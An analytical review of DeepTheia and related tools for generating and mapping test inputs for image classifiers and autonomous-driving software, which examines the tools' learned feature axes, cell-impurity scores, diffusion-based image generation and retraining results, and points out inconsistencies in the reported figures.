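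Zohdinasab and colleagues write that people could not define measurable features for ImageNet. They don't describe an attempt with human assessors like the one for digits, so this is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Crude axes such as average brightness or contrast would be easy to compute. They would probably explain little, but they would have made a useful baseline, which the paper lacks.

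### From a photograph to a cell

DeepTheia first runs the image through a network and records the activations of a late layer. By then the network has combined edges and colours into more complex patterns. The user can choose between two networks:

- The network under test, whose activations DeepTheia takes from the last layer before the softmax.
- VGG16, an image classifier from the University of Oxford. DeepTheia takes its activations from the last pooling layer, which produces 25,088 numbers for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

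DeepTheia uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce these numbers to the few that a grid needs. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. DeepTheia calculates these directions from the training images of one class, such as pizzas, and uses the first two as the grid's axes.

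In an invented example, the network produces only three activations, and one image differs from the average by (5, 10, 2). If the first direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the image's position on the first axis is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. If the second is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), its position on the second axis is −3 + 8 = 5. DeepTheia then multiplies each position by a scaling factor and rounds down, as DeepHyperion does. With a factor of 0.5, the image goes into cell (5, 2), and the third activation has no effect because its weight is 0 in both directions.

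With real images, the program reduces thousands of activations to two numbers, and the paper doesn't report how much of the variation they preserve. PCA also doesn't take into account whether the network failed. Its axes are the directions in which ordinary pizzas differ most, and those may have little to do with the classifier's errors. A property that hardly varies in the training images is unlikely to get an axis. For digits, this could easily apply to discontinuity, because broken 5s are rare in MNIST.

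When a developer retrains her own classifier, VGG16 stays the same, so an image keeps its cell on a map whose axes come from VGG16, as it does with structural features. Axes from the network under test change with every retraining, much as behavioural features do.

### Making new pizzas

For digits, DeepTheia moves control points on curves, exactly as DeepHyperion-CS does, so comparing the two tools isolates the effect of the axes. For photographs, DeepTheia uses Stable Diffusion.

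During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many small steps, and the model learns to predict the noise. The training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε′(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε is the noise the program added, xₜ is the noisy image at step t, and ε′ is the model's prediction of the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from a noisy one and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which another network expands at the end.

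DeepTheia gives the model a photograph as a reference and a text prompt that names the class, such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed". The model removes noise in 50 steps to produce a variation of the photograph. The researchers had already fine-tuned the model on all the ImageNet training images of the class and 200 images it had generated.

The DeepTheia paper estimates that fine-tuning a diffusion model typically takes several hours and notes that a developer has to do it only once per system. But each fine-tuning run in the paper covered only one class. At five hours per class, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 208 days on one machine. DeepTheia therefore replaces human work with computation, and the amount of computation depends on how many classes the developer wants to test.

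The article says that the prompt guarantees a picture of the right class. Zohdinasab's thesis says at one point that this holds "with high probability", which is a safer claim. In the earlier benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, people confirmed the label for 86% of the misclassified pizza images generated by a diffusion model, which is a good rate but not a guarantee. The DeepTheia study has no such check. The prompt may also limit the search, because asking for the best quality and extreme detail makes blurred and badly lit pictures less likely, and a classifier might well fail on those.

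### Measuring whether a cell is pure

On a useful map, the inputs in one cell should mostly fail or mostly pass. Zohdinasab and colleagues measure this with average cell impurity. The impurity of one cell is

impurity = 1 − (f² + c²)

where f is the share of its inputs that failed and c is the share that passed. If three of four inputs failed, the impurity is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. This is the probability that two inputs drawn at random from the cell, with replacement, have different outcomes. It ranges from 0, when all the inputs agree, to 0.5, when half of them fail. The score for the map is the average over all filled cells.

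A cell with one input always has an impurity of 0, whatever the network's real failure rate there. On the photograph maps, about 40% of the filled cells held a single input. The researchers note that this share was similar for both sources of axes, so it shouldn't favour either one, but these cells make all the scores look better. Without them, an average of 0.061 would rise to about 0.10.

Cells with few inputs have a milder form of the same problem. If a cell holds n independent inputs, its measured impurity is on average (n − 1)/n of the true value, which is half for two inputs and three quarters for four. Multiplying each cell's impurity by n/(n − 1) and leaving out the single-input cells would correct this.

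The score also doesn't measure whether cells differ from one another. A network that failed on every input would have an impurity of 0 in every cell, but its map would not help a developer identify which inputs cause failures.

### Learned and hand-made axes on digits

The researchers ran DeepTheia and DeepHyperion-CS ten times each, for an hour per run, on grids of 25 by 25 cells. They also placed the 5s from the MNIST test set on the same axes. To see how the network's quality affects the map, they deliberately trained a second, weaker classifier with a learning rate 1,000 times lower. Its accuracy was 88.12%, compared with 99.11% for the first.

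| Source of the axes | Cells filled by generated digits | Impurity, generated digits | Impurity, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 | 0.006 |
| People: rotation and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| People: rotation and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| The good classifier | 262.5 | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 346.3 | 0.052 | 0.008 |
| The weak classifier | 357.1 | 0.169 | 0.196 |

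The weak classifier's map has the most filled cells and by far the worst impurity. The researchers attribute the result to its poor axes and use this map to warn that coverage alone can mislead.

This may be true, but a more basic difference from the other rows is that the weak classifier must also have been the system under test. The good classifier made about 89 errors on the whole test set, too few to produce the reported impurity of 0.196. Even if all 89 were 5s, each in a separate cell with the maximum impurity, the average over the 278 cells that the test images fill on these axes would be only 0.16. Much of the impurity could therefore come from the weak classifier making more mistakes. Placing the good classifier's passes and failures on the weak classifier's axes would have tested the axes alone.

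The good classifier's axes gave the lowest impurity, but this is partly because the classifier calculates its label from the same late activations that supply the axes. Digits with similar activations tend to get the same label, and since every digit in the experiment should be a 5, they also tend to pass or fail together. The lateral-position axis for cars had a similar weakness. The VGG16 result is more informative because the classifier doesn't use VGG16 to choose its label. The VGG16 axes produced lower impurity than two of the three hand-made pairs and filled more cells than all three.

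The paper's comparisons with the third pair, rotation and boldness, are hard to reconcile with its numbers. It reports no significant difference in impurity between VGG16's axes (0.052 ± 0.007) and this pair (0.031 ± 0.005). If the ranges are standard deviations, a gap that large over ten runs is very unlikely to be chance. The paper also reports a large and significant advantage for the good classifier's axes, although their impurity was 0.028 ± 0.004, close to the pair's. The researchers may have swapped the two results. Either way, the best hand-made pair did about as well as the best learned axes on impurity and filled more cells.

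The differences in impurity on the test images are too small to mean much. On the axes of discontinuity and boldness, the test images fill 93 cells with an average impurity of 0.006, for a total of about 0.56. One cell with a single pass and a single failure would contribute almost all of that. On the good classifier's axes, the total is higher, about 0.9, but the average is lower because the images fill 225 cells.

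### Photographs filled more cells than the search

For ImageNet, the system under test was ResNet50, a widely used classifier with an accuracy of 81.17%. The researchers tested two classes, pizzas and teddy bears. Each run started from 100 training images and lasted three hours. They had no hand-made axes as a baseline, so they compared the generated images with the training images of the same class. The ordinary test set has only 50 images per class, which is too few for a map.

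| Class | Source of the axes | Cells filled: training images | Cells filled: generated | Impurity: training images | Impurity: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | ResNet50 | 276 | 146.4 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Pizza | VGG16 | 272 | 185.4 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| Teddy bear | ResNet50 | 229 | 163.9 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Teddy bear | VGG16 | 251 | 159.2 | 0.052 | 0.047 |

The axes from VGG16 gave lower impurity than those from ResNet50 in every comparison. This is probably the study's most useful finding for developers, because they can draw a map with a ready-made network before their own performs well.

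The search did much less well at filling the map. The generated images reached only 53% to 72% as many cells as the training images, whereas on digits the search had filled more cells than the test images did. A difference in the number of images may explain part of the gap. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and the paper doesn't report how many images DeepTheia generated, but a three-hour run would produce about 1,080 if each took ten seconds. A diffusion model that stays close to its reference photograph may also have trouble reaching new cells.

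Filling fewer cells wouldn't matter if the search had found failures where the training images showed none. The researchers counted such cells for DeepHyperion-CS but not for DeepTheia, and they don't report how many cells contained a failing photograph. So for photographs, there is no published evidence that illumination search revealed weaknesses a developer couldn't have found by placing existing images on the same axes.

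The paper summarises its results as impurity below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells. Not counting maps from the weak classifier, DeepTheia produced six kinds of map, and only the digit map with the good classifier's axes meets both conditions. The VGG16 digit map has an impurity above 0.04. All four photograph maps have fewer than 200 filled cells, and the two teddy bear maps among them also have an impurity above 0.04.

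### Similar images without a named feature

To find out whether the cells make sense to people, the researchers recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each question, workers saw four images from one cell beside four images from different cells, and chose the group whose images were more alike or answered that there was no difference. The study used ten cells per dataset and 40 people for each.

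For both digits and photographs, people chose the images from a single cell in 78.25% of answers. They chose the mixed group in 4% of answers for digits and 8.75% for photographs, and most of the rest saw no difference. (The three figures for digits add up to 100.75%, so at least one is wrong.)

The workers clearly saw a difference, but the comparison made it easy to see. The images in the mixed group came from cells at least nine steps apart, so the workers never compared a cell with its neighbours. They also saw only cells with at least four images, and many cells hold just one. The search produces images by slightly changing earlier ones, and variations of the same pizza would look alike on almost any map. The paper doesn't report whether the four images came from different seeds, and the study didn't repeat the comparison for cells on hand-made axes.

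This part of the study is headed "Understandability" in Zohdinasab's thesis and "Cohesiveness" in the 2026 article. The second heading is more accurate, because the workers judged only whether images looked alike. They didn't have to say what the images had in common or predict how an image would change along an axis.

Suppose a dark cell contains four misclassified photographs of pizza, all close-ups with a lot of melted cheese. The developer can't tell from the map whether the axis measures closeness, cheese, colour or some mixture of them. With a boldness axis, she would know how to make a digit that belongs in the next cell, but here she can only run more photographs through VGG16 and see which cells they fall in. She can still collect training data this way, by picking out the new photographs that fall in the dark cell, without knowing what the axis measures.

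Developers can learn more from tools that change named visual attributes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* found that fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to rely too heavily on local cues, such as objects that often appear together. Weakly supervised transformers, a different type of network trained on less precise labels, relied more on global features such as the surroundings. A developer could act on either finding, for example by collecting pictures of an object without the things that usually appear beside it.

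### Retraining on the generated images

Zohdinasab and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifiers on half of DeepTheia's failures and tested them on the other half. For photographs, they did this only with pizzas.

| System | Source of the axes | Original test set: before | After | Generated failures: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | The good classifier | 99.25% | 99.27% | 0% | 99.59% |
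| Digits | VGG16 | 99.25% | 99.27% | 0% | 99.96% |
| Pizzas | ResNet50 | 79.17% | 76.73% | 0% | 51.16% |
| Pizzas | VGG16 | 79.22% | 76.58% | 0% | 63.33% |

Both halves came from the same search runs, so near-copies may have inflated the gains, as in the DeepAtash experiments. The results for pizzas also varied widely (63.33% ± 28.18 points), which suggests that each run had few images to test.

The paper says that accuracy on the original ImageNet test set didn't drop significantly, but it fell by about 2.5 points, with a range of only ±0.03 after retraining. To keep ResNet50 from forgetting the other 999 classes, the researchers had added as many images of each class as there were generated pizzas. If that number was ten, as in the paper's illustration, about 40,000 test images remained, and a drop of 2.5 points means about 1,000 more mistakes. A developer would be unlikely to accept that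 many to recognise a few more pizzas.

The drop in accuracy comes mainly from the retraining method, not from DeepTheia's images. Accuracy fell by the same amount when the researchers retrained with ten plain pizza pictures from Stable Diffusion, their baseline for testing whether the search adds anything to ordinary image generation. They report that accuracy on the generated pictures rose only from 0.58% to 0.66% and conclude that DeepTheia's images are much more useful.

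Those percentages are almost certainly fractions, so the rise was from 58% to 66%. The paper describes the plain pictures as easily classified, which makes no sense if the network got more than 99% of them wrong. An average of 0.58% with a range of ± 0.16 is also practically impossible with only ten pictures, because one correct answer changes a run's accuracy by at least ten points.

The baseline gained about eight percentage points and DeepTheia gained 63, but on different test sets. Accuracy on DeepTheia's failures started at 0%, so it had more room to rise than accuracy on the plain pictures, more than half of which the network already recognised. A fair comparison would test both retrained networks on the same images, preferably real pizza photographs that ResNet50 had misclassified.

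### Dividing a generative model's latent space

Other researchers have also used learned axes, but to measure how thoroughly a test set covers the possible inputs. They usually use the latent variables of a variational autoencoder, the short list of numbers it produces for each image.

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance (2020)* divides each latent variable into sections that are equally likely to contain an ordinary input, then requires at least one test for every combination of sections. Eight variables with three sections each give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A variable might encode a digit's thickness, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can control which human-understandable property each variable encodes. DeepTheia's axes have the same limitation.

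Input Distribution Coverage, a later measure by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, requires far fewer tests. *TEASMA (2023)* explains that it uses an idea from combinatorial interaction testing, which covers every combination of a few variables at a time instead of all of them together. Eight variables form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of sections, which makes 252 combinations, and one test can cover 28 of them. Unlike a two-axis map, the measure can account for all eight variables, but it gives the developer a coverage score instead of a picture. It also works only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data, which is a serious restriction for a tester looking for unusual inputs.

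In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues use the same idea to generate tests. They choose combinations in the latent space, produce images from them with a generative model, and add constraints that steer generation towards rare inputs. They report that the method produces more varied tests than existing tools and is better at finding rare inputs that cause failures.

### Combining named features automatically

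Instance space analysis uses features that people can name but lets a program choose and combine them. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, applied it to 28,946 simulated drives of Baidu's Apollo software, of which 12,930 were unsafe. They described each drive with 61 features, including the weather, the traffic light and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

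The program first removes features that duplicate others or have almost no relation to the outcome. It groups the remaining ones by how strongly they correlate and tries every way of picking one feature from each group. It keeps the set that best predicts whether a drive was safe, which in this case had ten features. It then looks for two axes, each a weighted sum of the ten, by minimising

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², with Z = AF

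F holds the features of the drives, Y their outcomes and Z their positions on the map. The matrix A contains the weights that turn features into positions. B turns positions back into estimates of the features, and C turns positions into estimates of the outcomes. The first term is therefore small if the estimates of the features are accurate, and the second is small if the estimates of the outcomes are.

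The weights are published, so a developer can see what each axis means. The distance to the nearest obstacle has a weight of −0.51 on the horizontal axis, and the number of other vehicles has a weight of 0.64 on the vertical one. If the nearest obstacle is one standard deviation closer, the drive moves 0.51 to the right, where most of the unsafe drives are. But lowering the initial speed by 1.1 standard deviations moves it just as far, so the developer can't infer the cause from the position alone. Neelofar and Aleti therefore colour the map once for each feature.

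The method also addresses whether a blank area of the map could contain any inputs, which feature maps do not show. It takes every combination of the features' highest and lowest values (1,024 for ten features), removes those that the correlations make unlikely and projects the rest onto the map. The outline around these points marks the area that inputs could occupy, and coverage is the share of that area that the tests fill.

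However, the method uses the outcomes to choose the axes, so a clear separation between safe and unsafe drives is partly by design. Some features also come close to measuring the outcome itself. In the Apollo data, a drive counted as unsafe if the car broke the safety distance, and one of the ten features is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same method on 6,122 lane-keeping tests in BeamNG. They reduced 200 features to ten, five describing the road and five describing the drive. One of the driving features is the car's maximum altitude. The test roads are defined by flat coordinates, so a change in altitude may simply mean that the car had already left the road.

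Road length had the strongest correlation with the outcome, at −0.71. The negative sign appears to mean that the car left its lane more often on shorter roads. None of DeepHyperion's feature maps of roads could have shown this, because its roads are all about the same length.
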